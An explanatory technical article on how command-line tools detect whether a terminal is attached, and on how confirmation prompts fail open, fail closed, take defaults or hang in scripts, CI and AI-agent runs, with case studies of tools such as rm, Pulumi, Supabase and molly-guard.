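# Running command-line tools without a terminal: what happens to confirmation prompts, and what AI agents lose

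## How does a program know whether a person is there?

A command-line tool is a program that people run by typing its name into a text window. Programmers and system administrators use such tools to delete files, install software and change remote servers. A mistyped command can do permanent damage, so many tools show a confirmation prompt before they act. The prompt is usually one line ending in something like "Continue? [y/N]", where the capital N means that pressing Enter alone counts as no.

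A prompt is only useful if someone can answer it. Scripts (files of commands that run one after another) and continuous integration (CI) servers, which build, test and deploy code automatically, often run command-line tools with nobody watching. Coding agents, AI systems that run commands and edit files to carry out a task, now use the same tools in much the same way. Many tools therefore check whether anyone is there before they prompt. If nobody seems to be there, the tool may go ahead, refuse, use a default or hang. The check is decades old and has more to do with hardware than with people.

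### Streams and terminals

On Linux, macOS and other Unix-like systems, a program normally starts with three open channels. The Linux manual page *stdin(3)* lists them: standard input (0), which the program reads from; standard output (1), where it writes its results; and standard error (2), where it writes diagnostics and error messages. Whatever started the program determines where these lead. Usually that is the shell, the program that reads and runs typed commands, and by default it connects all three to the user's terminal. Typing `tool > log.txt` sends standard output to a file instead, and `echo y | tool` sends the output of `echo y` to the standard input of `tool` through a pipe.

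A terminal was once a physical machine with a keyboard and a printer or screen. The usual abbreviation, TTY, comes from "teletypewriter", as fish shell's *isatty* notes. Today a terminal is nearly always software that uses a pseudo-terminal (PTY), which Linux man-pages' *pty(7)* describes as a pair of virtual devices. One end behaves exactly like a classical terminal, and whatever a program writes to the other end arrives there as though someone had typed it. Terminal windows and remote logins over ssh both work this way, so almost everyone who types a command today reaches the tool through a pseudo-terminal. A tool therefore cannot treat a pseudo-terminal as a sign that a program, not a person, is running it.

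The standard check is a function called `isatty()`, which takes the number of a stream and returns 1 if the stream leads to a terminal and 0 if it does not. On Linux, the C library does this by requesting the stream's terminal settings from the operating system. A file or a pipe has none, so the request fails. In a shell script, the same check is `test -t 0`, which is true if stream 0 leads to a terminal, according to the GNU manual's page on *File type tests*.

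This procedure does not detect a person. The Open Group, the industry body that publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, warns on its *isatty* page that a positive result "does not necessarily indicate that a human being is available for interaction". Some other device could be connected to the line. The same warning appeared word for word on the *isatty* page of the Single UNIX Specification, Version 2, which dates from 1997.

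### One script, three runs

A ten-line script for the Bash shell shows what a program actually receives:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
file="$1"
read -r -p "Delete $file? [y/N] " answer
echo "read status: $?, answer: '$answer'"
if [ "$answer" = "y" ]; then
  rm -- "$file"
  echo "Deleted."
else
  echo "Kept."
fi
```

The third line prints the question and stores the reply. The fourth shows the reply and `read`'s exit status. Suppose the script is called `del`.

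Someone runs `./del notes.txt` at a keyboard, sees the question and presses y. The operating system normally holds typed characters until the end of the line, so the script receives nothing until the person presses Enter. It then receives two bytes, the letter y and a newline. `read` drops the newline and returns status 0, and the script deletes the file.

**With "y" piped in**, the command is `echo y | ./del notes.txt`. The script receives the same two bytes, finishes `read` with the same status and deletes the file. The one visible difference is that the question never appears on the screen, because Bash prints the `-p` question only if the input comes from a terminal, as the Bash tutorial *Catching user input* explains. The bytes are the same whether a person at the keyboard typed `echo y` as a deliberate answer or the line sits in a script that someone wrote two years ago and forgot.

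**With input from /dev/null.** The third command is `./del notes.txt < /dev/null`. The file `/dev/null` is a special device, and every read from it returns end of file, according to Linux man-pages' *null(4)* (2025). End of file is a read that returns zero bytes, rather than a character such as `y`, and it means that no more input will come. The shell's `read` then finishes with status 1, which The Open Group reserves for end of file (0 means success, and anything above 1 an error). The answer is empty, so the script prints "Kept."

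The file survived that last run because the script's fifth line deletes it only if the answer is y. With a "[Y/n]" prompt, the programmer might have written that line to delete the file unless the answer was n, and the same empty answer would have removed it. In Python, by contrast, the built-in `input()` function raises an error when it reaches end of file before reading anything, as Real Python's *EOFError* describes, and the program crashes unless it handles that error.

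If the piped y comes without a newline, as in `printf y | ./del notes.txt`, `read` reaches end of file and returns status 1, but it still stores the y. The script checks only the letter, so it deletes the file. If standard input is a pipe that another program holds open without writing to it, `read` waits, because it receives neither bytes nor an end of file.

In all of these runs, Bash checked for a terminal only to decide whether to show the question, and the script read an answer either way. Adding `[ -t 0 ] || exit 1` above the third line would make the script stop whenever standard input is not a terminal, which covers both the pipe and `/dev/null`. It would also stop the script for a person who typed `echo y` on purpose. The check can just as easily pass when no person is there. The Unix program `expect` starts another program on a pseudo-terminal, waits for particular text and writes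 a reply that someone prepared earlier. Run that way, the script passes the terminal check, prints its question and receives a y and a newline.

### Which stream to test

`isatty()` tests one stream at a time, and standard input, standard output and standard error can each be connected to something different. The table shows some common cases, assuming the person is working in an ordinary terminal window.

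| Command | Standard input | Standard output | Can a person answer on standard input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tool` | terminal | terminal | yes |
| `tool > log.txt` | terminal | file | yes, if the question goes to standard error |
| `echo y \| tool` | pipe | terminal | no |
| `tool < /dev/null` | null device | terminal | no |

A tool reads the reply to a prompt from standard input, so that is the stream to test before asking. *Command Line Interface Guidelines*, an open-source guide by Prasad, Firshman and colleagues for people who build these tools, recommends this test and calls it "a pretty reliable way" to tell whether a script is running the command. For progress animations, the guide recommends testing standard output instead, because they would clutter a log file. For colour, it recommends testing each output stream separately, since someone who pipes results into another program still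 reads the error messages on screen.

Programs differ in which streams they check. A small Go package on the code-hosting site Tangled treats a session as interactive only if standard input and standard output are both terminals. Bash's documented rule has changed. According to *Is This Shell Interactive?*, from an early edition of the Bash Reference Manual, a shell is interactive if its input and output are terminals. A later edition, preserved as manpagez's *What is an Interactive Shell?* (2014), replaces output with error output, so a shell whose standard output is piped into a log can still be interactive. In both editions, the `-i` option forces a shell to be interactive.

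Testing only standard output gives the wrong answer in the last two rows of the table. With `tool < /dev/null`, for example, standard output is still a terminal, so the check passes, but the program would read end of file immediately if it asked a question.

The same shortcut can misidentify people as machines. incur, a framework for building command-line tools, treats the caller as an AI agent whenever standard output is not a terminal, according to its *agent detection* documentation. A person who types `my-cli deploy | jq` to format the result with another program therefore counts as an agent. *react-native-directory-cli 0.1.0*, a small tool for searching a catalogue of software packages, is more careful. Its source code on Docs.rs tests standard output to choose the format of its results and standard input to decide whether to skip its questions.

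### The CI variable

Testing the right stream still gives the wrong answer if the machine running the tool provides a pseudo-terminal, as some build servers do. For instance, the program that runs jobs for the CI service Buildkite uses one by default, so a tool in such a job finds a terminal on every stream even though nobody is there.

For this reason many tools also check an environment variable named `CI`. Environment variables are named pieces of text that a program passes to the programs it starts, and most CI systems set this one. The npm package *is-interactive*, for JavaScript programs, treats a stream as interactive if it is a terminal, the terminal is not "dumb" (a type that can show plain text and little else), and the program is not running in CI. By default the package tests standard output, because it is meant for deciding whether to show things like animations. A programmer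 who used it to decide whether to show a confirmation prompt would have to test standard input separately.

Some programs also look for variables set by particular CI products. The Tangled package does this with a list that starts with `CI` and `CONTINUOUS_INTEGRATION`. The documentation for is-interactive argues against such lists because they go out of date, can misfire, and can change a tool's behaviour without warning when someone adds a new product. It argues that it is simpler for CI systems to identify themselves. That is sensible, but it depends on convention. A build server that does not set `CI` goes undetected, and a person with the variable set on their laptop will look like a build server.

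A few tools have begun to look for AI agents the same way. The package-search tool checks for `CLAUDECODE`, `CODEX` and `CODEX_CI`, which point to the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. If it finds any of them, it skips its prompts, even when standard input is a terminal.

### Going around standard input

Some programs need an answer from the keyboard even when standard input is busy. Someone who runs `cat backup.sql | ssh server mysql` is using standard input to send a database backup to another machine. If ssh read the login password from the same stream, it would consume the first line of the backup. It reads the password from `/dev/tty` instead. Linux man-pages' *tty(4)* (2025) describes this special file as a synonym for the process's controlling terminal, "if any". The controlling terminal is the one the login session belongs to, even if all three standard streams are redirected elsewhere.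 The command sudo, which runs other commands with administrator rights, also reads passwords from the terminal, unless the caller adds the option `-S` to make it read from standard input.

Scripts can do this too. *Interactive and non-interactive shells and scripts* points out that a script can still reach its terminal, even though the shell running it is always non-interactive. If the third line of `del` ended in `< /dev/tty`, then `echo y | ./del notes.txt` would ignore the piped y and ask whoever is at the keyboard. On a server where the process has no controlling terminal, opening `/dev/tty` would fail, and the script would print an error and keep the file.

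For a dangerous command, reading the answer from `/dev/tty` is stricter than testing standard input, because a pipe can no longer supply it. But this still only checks for a device, so a program like `expect` can make its pseudo-terminal the command's controlling terminal and send a prepared reply through `/dev/tty` without a person present.

### Two expected callers

`isatty()` goes back at least to 4.3BSD, a version of Unix from 1986, according to Linux man-pages' *isatty(3)*. AI agents that run commands came decades later. The function reports only whether a stream is connected to a terminal, and its documentation has little about who might be calling. The assumption about callers is easier to see in advice on using the function. According to Prasad and colleagues, either someone is at a terminal and the tool can ask, or the command is running in a script and the tool should require an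 explicit option such as `--force`. A person is still responsible for the decision in the script, because they wrote the command, added the option, and could have tested the result before leaving it to run alone.

A coding agent chooses a command and its options when it runs them, much as a person at a keyboard would. But if the software around the model runs the command without a terminal, `isatty()` returns 0, as it would for a script that somebody had checked beforehand.

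## What happens to a confirmation when nobody can answer it?

When a tool needs confirmation but finds no terminal, programmers have usually decided in a line or two of code what it does next. Some let the tool proceed as if the answer were yes, which is called failing open. Others make it stop with an error, which is called failing closed. A tool can also use the prompt's default, the answer it would record if someone just pressed Enter. It may also wait for a reply that never comes, or skip the work and report success, but programmers rarely intend either.

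A script or an agent learns what happened mostly from the exit status, which is 0 for success. A tool that proceeds without an answer and a tool that skips the work can both return 0. A caller that checks only the status therefore can't tell whether a deployment ran without confirmation or didn't run at all.

### Going ahead

The code for failing open is short:

```
if standard input is a terminal:
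    approved = ask("Apply 3 changes? [y/N]")
else:
    approved = yes
```

The standard Unix command for deleting files, `rm`, works this way for one kind of file. If the user lacks permission to write to a file, `rm` asks before deleting it. Unix decides whether someone may delete a file by looking at the directory that holds it, so the deletion would often succeed, and the question is all that stands in the way. The Open Group gives the POSIX rule for asking as a condition:

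```
if ((NOT f_option) AND
    ((not_writable AND input_is_terminal) OR i_option))
```

Here `f_option` means the user passed `-f`, which suppresses questions, and `i_option` means the user passed `-i`, which asks about every file. Suppose `notes.txt` is write-protected. If someone types `rm notes.txt` at a keyboard, `rm` asks before deleting the file, because `not_writable` and `input_is_terminal` are both true. With `rm notes.txt < /dev/null`, `input_is_terminal` is false, so the whole condition is false, and `rm` deletes the file without asking and returns 0.

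If a file is writable, `rm` without `-i` deletes it without asking, with or without a terminal, so a script loses no protection there. The difference can still be large when deleting a directory with `-r`, because the rule applies to each file inside. For example, the version-control program Git stores its data in read-only files, so a person who runs `rm -r project` on a Git repository can get many prompts, while a script that runs the same command gets none.

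The same problem is more serious with databases. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers a hosted database called D1. Developers change its structure with migrations, which are files of instructions that add or delete tables and columns. According to Cloudflare's *Wrangler commands*, `wrangler d1 migrations apply` normally lists the migrations and asks for confirmation. In CI or any other non-interactive run, it skips the confirmation but still takes a backup.

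Wrangler's backup doesn't depend on anyone being at the keyboard. But Cloudflare's wording suggests that Wrangler takes it after applying the migrations, so it might not contain a column that a migration has just deleted. Wrangler also undoes a migration that ends in an error, but deleting the wrong column doesn't cause one. The better remedy is probably `d1 time-travel restore`, a separate command that returns a database to a chosen moment in the last 30 days.

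The Debian package molly-guard protects against a different accident, in which an administrator logged in to several machines reboots the wrong one. It puts a wrapper around the commands for shutting down and rebooting. The wrapper first runs a set of check scripts, and all of them have to succeed before the real command runs, as the manual page, Debian's *molly-guard*, explains. One of these scripts, krafft's *30-query-hostname*, asks anyone connected over ssh to type the name of the machine. Before it gets to the question, it runs this line:

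```bash
test -t 0 || exit 0
```

If standard input is not a terminal, the script exits immediately with status 0. The wrapper treats that as a pass, and the machine goes down. This happens with a command such as `ssh web1 reboot`, because ssh does not normally set up a terminal on the remote machine when it is given a command to run. An administrator who meant to type `web2` sees no prompt, although the package exists to catch this kind of mistake.

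Blocking such runs could do real damage, because a program that shuts a server down when its backup battery runs low cannot type a hostname. krafft seems to have been undecided. An earlier revision, krafft's *30-ask-hostname*, replaced the line with an error, "not connected to a terminal", and exit status 1, but the later script went back to letting the command through.

In November 2023 molly-guard's maintainers added another exemption, for runs by configuration-management software, which administrators use to control many machines at once. So far the package detects only Ansible, according to Debian's *changelog 0.8.6* (2026). The exemption would be unnecessary if the terminal test already let every automated run through, so presumably some Ansible runs do have a terminal.

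BossHogg, a command-line client for the analytics service PostHog that its developers describe as "agent-first", deliberately fails open. A comment in the 2026 source code reads, "Destructive actions auto-confirm in non-TTY mode." An agent therefore never gets stuck at a prompt, but its deletions run without confirmation. The comment also rules out prompts whenever standard output is not a terminal. By that rule, a person who pipes the result of a delete command into another program would not be asked to confirm either.

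### Refusing

A tool that fails closed needs one more branch, because scripts must have some way to give permission. They usually do it with a skip flag, an option such as `--yes` that answers the prompt in advance:

```
if the caller passed --yes:
    approved = yes
else if standard input is not a terminal:
    print "no terminal: pass --yes to run this command"
    exit 1
else:
    approved = ask("Apply 3 changes? [y/N]")
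```

The source code of rustauth-cli, a small set of command-line tools from RustAuth, follows this pattern almost line for line. Its error message names the missing flag, so anyone who reads it also learns how to get past the error.

Pulumi used to proceed when nobody could answer a confirmation prompt, but later began to refuse. The tool creates, changes and deletes cloud servers and databases as specified in its users' code. Until version 2.0.0, released on 16 April 2020, it treated every non-interactive run as though the caller had passed `--yes`. From that version on, callers had to pass the flag themselves in non-interactive runs of `pulumi up`, which applies changes, and of `destroy`, `refresh` and `new`.

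Pulumi's *Changelog* counts a run as non-interactive if it happens on CI or if its output goes to another process. The second condition could apply even to someone at a keyboard. Under the old rule, someone who typed `pulumi destroy | tee log.txt` to save the output would have approved the deletion just by adding the pipe.

In a thread in Pulumi's chat archive, one participant explains that the change was meant to fix "a real risk of accidentally auto-accepting an update". Users in the thread mostly accepted that reason, but the change broke their builds, because CI jobs that installed the latest version of Pulumi and didn't pass `--yes` now failed. One user ran the same deployment scripts in CI and by hand, so adding `--yes` would have made them dangerous to run on a laptop, and leaving it out made them fail in CI. Another participant thought the script should handle that difference, and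 wanted the permission to be visible in the command. Four weeks later, version 2.2.0 added an environment variable, `PULUMI_SKIP_CONFIRMATIONS`, that restores the old behaviour on any machine where it is set.

Version 2.0 also exposed a detection error. In another thread from Pulumi's archive, a user working at a keyboard got an error message that `--yes` was required "when running in non-interactive mode". This happened in the fish shell but not in bash. Under version 1, the same mistake would have applied the update without asking, and the user might have thought they had missed the prompt.

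### Taking the default

Some programmers avoid choosing between open and closed for the whole tool. They write one function for all of its questions and let each question's default decide:

```
function confirm(question, default):
    if standard input is not a terminal:
        return default
    return ask(question, default)

confirm("Delete the old database? [Y/n]", default = yes)   # deletes it
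confirm("Delete the old database? [y/N]", default = no)    # keeps it
```

The two calls look nearly the same, and at a keyboard the difference is small, because the person sees the question either way and can type the other letter. Without a terminal, the default shown by the capital letter determines the outcome. The programmer may have chosen that default only to save people a keystroke on a question they nearly always answer with yes.

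pkg.go.dev (2026), the documentation site for the Go programming language, lists a function of exactly this kind. `Confirm` takes a question and a default value, and it returns the default if there is no interactive terminal. As described, it returns the same "no" whether a person declined or nobody was there, so the program that called it has no obvious way to report the second case as an error. A neighbouring function in the package opens a text editor so that the user can revise a piece of text. If standard input is not a terminal, it returns the text unedited.

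Defaults also change between versions. The command `supabase db pull`, from the database company Supabase, copies a database's structure into local files and can then update a history table in that database. Snap's *Supabase CLI*, an older edition of the command reference that Snap still hosted in July 2026, shows the prompt for that update with "[Y/n]", meaning the default is Yes. In Supabase's reference from November 2026, the default is No. If the tool took the default whenever it could not prompt, upgrading would have silently stopped unattended runs from updating the table.

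An option named `--yes` doesn't always answer yes, either. In Prisma's *global flags*, a list of options for a database toolkit, `--yes` accepts each prompt's default, which may be no. Prompts that ask for consent need a separate option, `--confirm`, with a token for the particular question. In Cloudflare's `d1 execute`, `--yes` does answer yes to every prompt.

### Waiting for an answer that never comes

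A tool hangs if it reads a reply from a stream that stays open and empty:

```
print "Apply 3 changes? [Y/n]"
answer = read one line from standard input    # waits for a newline or end of file
```

In 2024, `supabase db push`, which applies a developer's local migrations to a remote database, had recently started to ask for confirmation. After looking at the code change, psteinroe (2024), in *db push not defaulting to yes in non-interactive shell*, expected the tool to answer yes by itself when there was no terminal. Instead, the command hung forever during a deployment on GitHub's CI service, where a program called turbo started the deployment script, which then started `supabase`.

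According to a reply on the issue, the problem arose because a parent process started `supabase` without closing its standard input. Presumably the tool tried to read an answer and received neither text nor an end of file. Supabase had designed the command to fail open, but here it did nothing. psteinroe got around the problem by putting `yes |` in front of the command, which sends it repeated y's, and Supabase promised a fix in the next release.

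A hang is safer than an unwanted migration because it leaves the database unchanged. But it blocks the whole deployment until someone notices or the CI service times out, and the log may show only the unanswered prompt.

Supabase has since reversed its rule. In the November 2026 reference, it requires `--yes` for unattended runs of several commands that change a hosted database, including `pull`, `db pull` and `test db`. The tool no longer reads piped answers, so psteinroe's `yes |` would have no effect on these commands. Callers can also set the variable `SUPABASE_YES` in their shell, but the tool ignores it in a project's `.env` file, a settings file that would apply to anyone working in the project folder. The description of `--yes` covers "hosted changes" in general, so by that wording `db push` to a hosted database should now need it too.

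One check in `supabase pull` is stricter without a terminal. The command overwrites local files, so it first looks for uncommitted Git changes. If it finds any in an interactive run, it adds a warning about them to its confirmation question. In a non-interactive run, it stops unless the caller passes `--force` as well as `--yes`.

### Reporting success without doing the work

A tool can also read an empty answer, treat it as no and finish normally:

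```
answer = read one line from standard input    # end of file: the answer is empty
if answer is not "y":
    exit 0
```

Exit status 0 makes sense for a person who has just typed n, since the tool did what they wanted. POSIX applies the same reasoning to `rm -i`, which returns 0 even if the user declined to delete a file, provided nothing else went wrong. It also reads standard input when that isn't a terminal. If a script runs `rm -i old.log < /dev/null && echo cleaned`, `rm` reads end of file instead of a yes, so it keeps the file and returns 0. The script then prints "cleaned" with `old.log` still in place.

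When there is no terminal, plain `rm` deletes a write-protected file without prompting, but `rm -i` can prompt, receive no answer, and report success even though it hasn't deleted the file.

The consequences were more confusing in issue 6778 (2023) of pnpm, a program that installs the libraries a JavaScript project needs. A user was building a Docker image, which packages an application with everything it needs to run, and the build ran `pnpm install` with nobody there to answer prompts. The user reported that the command "did not fail", but `node_modules`, the folder that should have held the libraries, was empty. A confirmation prompt appeared only when the user ran the same command by hand inside the container, and the installation worked after the user answered Y.

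The option that turns off this prompt is called `confirmModulesPurge`, so the question was probably whether pnpm could clear out the existing folder first. The issue's title describes the command as hanging, but the description underneath doesn't match that, and it is more detailed and probably more accurate. If the description is right, the build would have continued, and the missing libraries might have gone unnoticed until someone tried to start the application. The issue was still open in May 2026.

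Other people who use pnpm in automated builds have worked around its prompts. In a change to packaging recipes for the Nix package manager, Gutyina put `CI=true` in front of `pnpm prune`, which removes libraries a project no longer needs, to "make sure there are no prompts". Gutyina set the variable only for its effect on pnpm's prompts, so in practice it works as a skip flag.

### Approving by mistake

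A tool can fail open without anyone having chosen it. CleverAgents, a project that develops its software with AI agents, had a function that asked the user before running a database migration. Reduced to its outline, it worked like this:

```
try:
    return ask("Apply this migration?")
on any error:
    write the error to the debug log
    return yes
```

Programmers write handlers like this so that a minor fault doesn't crash the program. Here the fault was that the tool could not ask for confirmation, and the function treated that as approval. This could happen if standard input was broken or the library that displays the prompt was missing. The tool logged the error only at debug level, which most users never see, so to them the migration would have looked approved.

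The project merged a correction on 24 April 2026. According to CleverAgents' *fix(migration): reject migrations on prompt failure instead of auto-approving* (2026), the function now catches only errors that suggest a non-interactive run, then rejects the migration and logs a visible warning. It also rejects the migration if standard input is not a terminal. The notes explain that users who relied on the automatic approval can set an environment variable or pass `--yes`. As with Pulumi, some deployments may have depended on the prompt being skipped.

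This kind of mistake is hard to find by testing at a keyboard, because the prompt works there. The new tests for the function simulate the failures, for example by making the prompt hit end of file and checking that the function returns a rejection.

### Ten tools compared

The table collects the cases above. It covers only tools whose behaviour someone wrote down, in several cases because something had gone wrong, so the number of rows of each kind doesn't show how common that behaviour is. Each date is that of the documentation, code or report.

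| Tool and command | Without a terminal | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm` on a write-protected file | Fails open | The Open Group | 2024 |
| `rm -i` | Reads standard input anyway; without a yes, keeps the file and returns 0 | The Open Group | 2024 |
| Wrangler, `d1 migrations apply` | Fails open, with a backup | Cloudflare | November 2026 |
| molly-guard, hostname check | Fails open | krafft | undated |
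| BossHogg, destructive commands | Fails open | BossHogg | 2026 |
| Pulumi before 2.0.0, `up` and `destroy` | Failed open | Pulumi | April 2020 |
| Pulumi 2.0.0, same commands | Fails closed | Pulumi | April 2020 |
| Supabase 1.164.1, `db push` | Hung in one CI setup, though meant to fail open | psteinroe | May 2024 |
| Supabase, `db pull` from a hosted database | Fails closed | Supabase | November 2026 |
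| rustauth-cli, commands that confirm | Fails closed | RustAuth | undated |
| Go function `Confirm` | Takes the default | pkg.go.dev | February 2026 |
| pnpm 8.6.6, `install` | Ended without an error or any libraries | pnpm | July 2023 |
| CleverAgents, migrations before the fix | Failed open by mistake | CleverAgents | April 2026 |

### Can a user find out beforehand?

Cloudflare's entry for `d1 migrations apply` is clear because the sentence about skipped confirmations is right next to the command. The same page lists an option to skip confirmation for `d1 delete`, which deletes a whole database, but doesn't cover non-interactive runs of that command. Someone who has read the first entry might guess that `d1 delete` also proceeds without confirmation, while someone who has used Pulumi might guess that it refuses to run.

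The `db push` entry in the older Supabase reference hosted by Snap does not mention a confirmation prompt, although psteinroe's report shows that the command had one by 2024. A developer who relied on that entry would not have known about the prompt or what happened to it in CI.

molly-guard's documentation has become less clear over the years. An old package description, Launchpad's *Binary package “molly-guard” in ubuntu trusty*, noted that the tool should "not get in the way if called non-interactively, or locally". The version from April 2026, Debian's *control 0.8.6*, has dropped that sentence. It still describes the hostname question as something that happens when someone calls the command "interactively over an SSH session", so a careful reader could work out the rest. The manual has a list of situations that are "still UNGUARDED", with entries for particular combinations of sudo,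 screen and remote windows. A command with no terminal is not on the list, perhaps because krafft intended that gap and was listing only the ones he had failed to close.

BossHogg's rule is in a source-code comment that refers to a conventions file, where few users would look. CleverAgents had no documented rule before the fix, because the behaviour was a bug.

A tool that fails closed shows the caller an error before anything changes, even if the caller has read nothing beforehand. Wrangler prints the progress of each migration, but by then the database is already changing.

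Most of this documentation is also written for CI jobs or prewritten scripts. Supabase's reference, however, lists both agents and scripts as callers that must pass `--yes`. The tool tries to detect agents, and users can correct a wrong result with the `--agent` option. BossHogg's developers also had agents in mind, and they decided to let an agent's deletions go through without confirmation.

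## How do people switch confirmations off on purpose?

BossHogg's developers made that choice for all their users, but with most tools, the person who writes the command makes it. They can add a skip flag, set an environment variable, save a setting on the machine, or feed the tool prepared answers. These methods last for different lengths of time and don't all answer the same questions. For example, `-y` answers yes and `DEBIAN_FRONTEND=noninteractive` accepts defaults, though scripts often put them side by side as if they did the same job.

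### One upgrade, four sources of questions

On Debian, a widely used version of Linux, administrators install and upgrade software with `apt-get`, which downloads packages and hands them to a lower-level program, `dpkg`. The Debian Handbook's *Automatic Upgrades* explains that questions can come from four places during a single upgrade, and each place needs its own setting to turn them off.

| Source of the question | What it asks about | Switch | Answer that results |
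|---|---|---|---|
| `apt-get` | Whether to go ahead with the listed packages | `-y` | Yes |
| `dpkg` | Whether to replace a configuration file that someone has edited | `--force-confdef` and `--force-confold` | The default if there is one, otherwise keep the edited file |
| debconf, which collects settings for packages | How to set up a package | `DEBIAN_FRONTEND=noninteractive` | The package maintainer's default |
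| Scripts inside the packages | Anything | `< /dev/null` or a stream of newlines | Usually the default |

The handbook calls the last source the hardest to silence and warns that neither method is completely reliable. *Non-interactive Apt*, a short guide to the same problem, adds a fifth switch, `NEEDSRESTART_MODE=a`, for questions about restarting background services.

According to Debian's *apt-get* manual page, the `-y` flag answers yes to every prompt. `apt-get` still aborts if the upgrade would do something unusually risky, such as removing a package that the system needs in order to work or installing one whose origin `apt-get` cannot verify.

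People who found `-y` too weak could use `--force-yes`, which overrode those checks as well. In *How to automatically apt-get?*, Wolf (2007) had added it to an upgrade script because `dpkg` still asked about a configuration file when the script used `--yes`. Wolf didn't care which version of the file was kept. But `--force-yes` controls safety checks in `apt-get`, so it was unlikely to answer a question from `dpkg`, and it also let the script install unverified packages. Another participant had asked, "Are you trying to break your system on purpose?" APT, which includes `apt-get`, replaced the flag in version 1.1 with four narrower ones, such as `--allow-downgrades` and `--allow-remove-essential`.

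Some flags also turn off confirmations even though their names don't suggest it. In `apt-get`, `-q` shortens the output for log files, while `-qq` shortens it further and switches on `-y`. The manual advises against using `-qq` without another option that prevents changes, because `apt-get` "may decide to do something you did not expect".

### Variables that last for a session

A flag affects one command. An environment variable set with `export` affects every program that the shell starts afterwards, until the session ends.

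Setting `DEBIAN_FRONTEND=noninteractive` makes debconf use the default answer to every question. This includes questions with "high" priority, which Debian's *debconf* manual page defines as those without a reasonable default. An administrator who wants other answers can store them in debconf's database beforehand. This is called preseeding. By default, debconf doesn't mark the skipped questions as seen, so a later interactive run can presumably still ask them.

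Other variables have less predictable effects because several programs may use the same variable name. For example, `NONINTERACTIVE=1` skips the confirmation step in the installer for Homebrew, a package manager (a tool for installing other software) used mostly on macOS. It has no effect on `brew install`, the command people run once Homebrew is in place. Recent versions of `brew install` ask for confirmation before installing a package that needs other packages. *Homebrew brew install hangs on macOS executors*, published by the CI company CircleCI, explains to customers that jobs that set `NONINTERACTIVE=1` could still stop at this new prompt. Setting `HOMEBREW_NO_ASK=1` skips it.

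Setting `NONINTERACTIVE` can also switch off more confirmations than the person intended. A script called `confirm.sh`, in a project on Stanford University's code server, makes people confirm before they run commands that destroy cloud resources. According to otica-integrator-test's notes in *Merge branch 'agent/issue-2' into 'main'*, the script approves the action without asking if `NONINTERACTIVE` has any value, so even `NONINTERACTIVE=0` and `NONINTERACTIVE=false` would count as approval. Someone who typed `export NONINTERACTIVE=1` to install Homebrew and later ran one of these commands in the same session would not be asked to confirm.

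The `CI` variable has the widest reach because so many tools check it. Gutyina set it on a single command to stop pnpm from prompting. If someone exports it instead, the Homebrew installer and any other tool that checks for it will also run non-interactively.

`sudo` normally discards most of the caller's environment, so the variable in `DEBIAN_FRONTEND=noninteractive sudo apt-get upgrade` usually doesn't reach debconf. *Non-interactive Apt* points out that the variable has to come after `sudo`.

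### Settings that stay on the machine

Many of the options in the `apt-get` manual have a matching configuration item. For `-y` it is `APT::Get::Assume-Yes`. An administrator who puts this line in APT's configuration gives permission for all later runs on that machine:

```
APT::Get::Assume-Yes "true";
```

Running `dpkg-reconfigure debconf` and choosing the non-interactive option does the same for package settings, except that debconf then takes defaults.

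A saved setting that turns off confirmations doesn't appear in the command. If a colleague types `apt-get remove nginx` a year later, `apt-get` removes the package without a confirmation prompt, and nothing on the screen shows why. The person who saved the setting may have wanted it only for nightly upgrades.

### Answering everything with yes

The Unix program `yes` prints a line containing the letter y, again and again, until something stops it. GNU coreutils' *yes* manual page describes little else, apart from the option to print some other text. Its main use is in commands like `yes | installer`, which work as follows:

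1. The shell starts both programs at about the same time, with a pipe between them.
2. `yes` fills the pipe almost immediately. On Linux a pipe normally holds 65,536 bytes, and each answer takes two, so more than 32,000 answers are usually waiting before the installer has printed its first question.
3. The installer asks "Install 12 packages? [y/N]", reads one line and gets a y.
4. If it then asks "Overwrite your existing settings? [y/N]", it gets another y. Any program that the installer starts normally shares its standard input, so that program's questions get a y as well.
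5. The installer exits. The next time `yes` tries to write to the pipe, the operating system stops it because nothing is reading the other end.

When `yes` is forced to end, a CI job can stop even though the installation succeeded. Many CI jobs use a Bash option called `pipefail`, which makes a pipeline fail if any program in it fails, and Bash counts the forced end of `yes` as a failure, with status 141.

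`yes` works even if nobody knows the questions in advance, which makes it both convenient and risky. CircleCI lists `yes | brew install` as a working way past Homebrew's new question, though less explicit than the variable or a flag. A script that already had `yes |` in front of `brew install` would have kept running after the upgrade and approved a question that didn't exist when someone wrote the script.

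`y` also isn't always a sensible answer. An installer that asks for a folder name could create a folder called "y". `confirm.sh` accepts only a capital Y, so it would treat the output of `yes` as a refusal. For questions like these, `yes ''` is safer because it sends empty lines, which programs usually treat as accepting the default. The script that the Debian Handbook recommends for automatic upgrades uses `yes ''` together with the switches in the table above.

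`yes` has no effect on a program that reads its answer from `/dev/tty`. In `yes | sudo apt-get install nginx`, for example, `sudo` reads the password from `/dev/tty`, so the y's go to `apt-get`.

Piping in answers from `yes` also fails if the program refuses to prompt without a terminal. In *Detach postgres from non-interactive terminal*, a post on the forum of the hosting company Fly.io, a developer describes trying to disconnect a database from an application in an automated job. The developer reports that `flyctl postgres detach` stopped with "Error: prompt: non interactive" and that piping in `yes` didn't help. A y would probably not have helped anyway, because the user had to choose which connection to remove, and the command had no flag for that choice. The reply pointed to a source code comment acknowledging the limitation. It suggested bypassing the command by deleting the stored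 password, removing the database user with SQL, and finding out which request `flyctl` sends to finish the job.

### Piping a script into a shell

Many projects tell new users to install their software with a command of the form `curl ... | sh`. `curl` downloads a script, and the shell runs it as it arrives through the pipe. This means that the script itself occupies standard input, where a prompt would normally look for an answer. Suppose the script contains these lines:

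```bash
read -r -p "Remove the old version first? [y/N] " answer
if [ "$answer" = "y" ]; then
  rm -rf /opt/tool
fi
echo "Installing..."
```

Someone who saves the script and runs it at a keyboard sees the question and can answer it. With `curl ... | bash`, Bash takes the first line from the pipe and runs it. `read` then stores the second line of the script as the answer, without showing the question. Bash then runs the third line, which deletes the old version, because the condition that should have protected it is now in the variable `answer`. On the fourth line, Bash finds a `fi` without an `if`, reports a syntax error and stops before installing anything.

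Authors can prevent this by putting the whole script inside a function and calling the function on the last line. The shell then reads the whole script before running any of it, so `read` finds only the end of the file.

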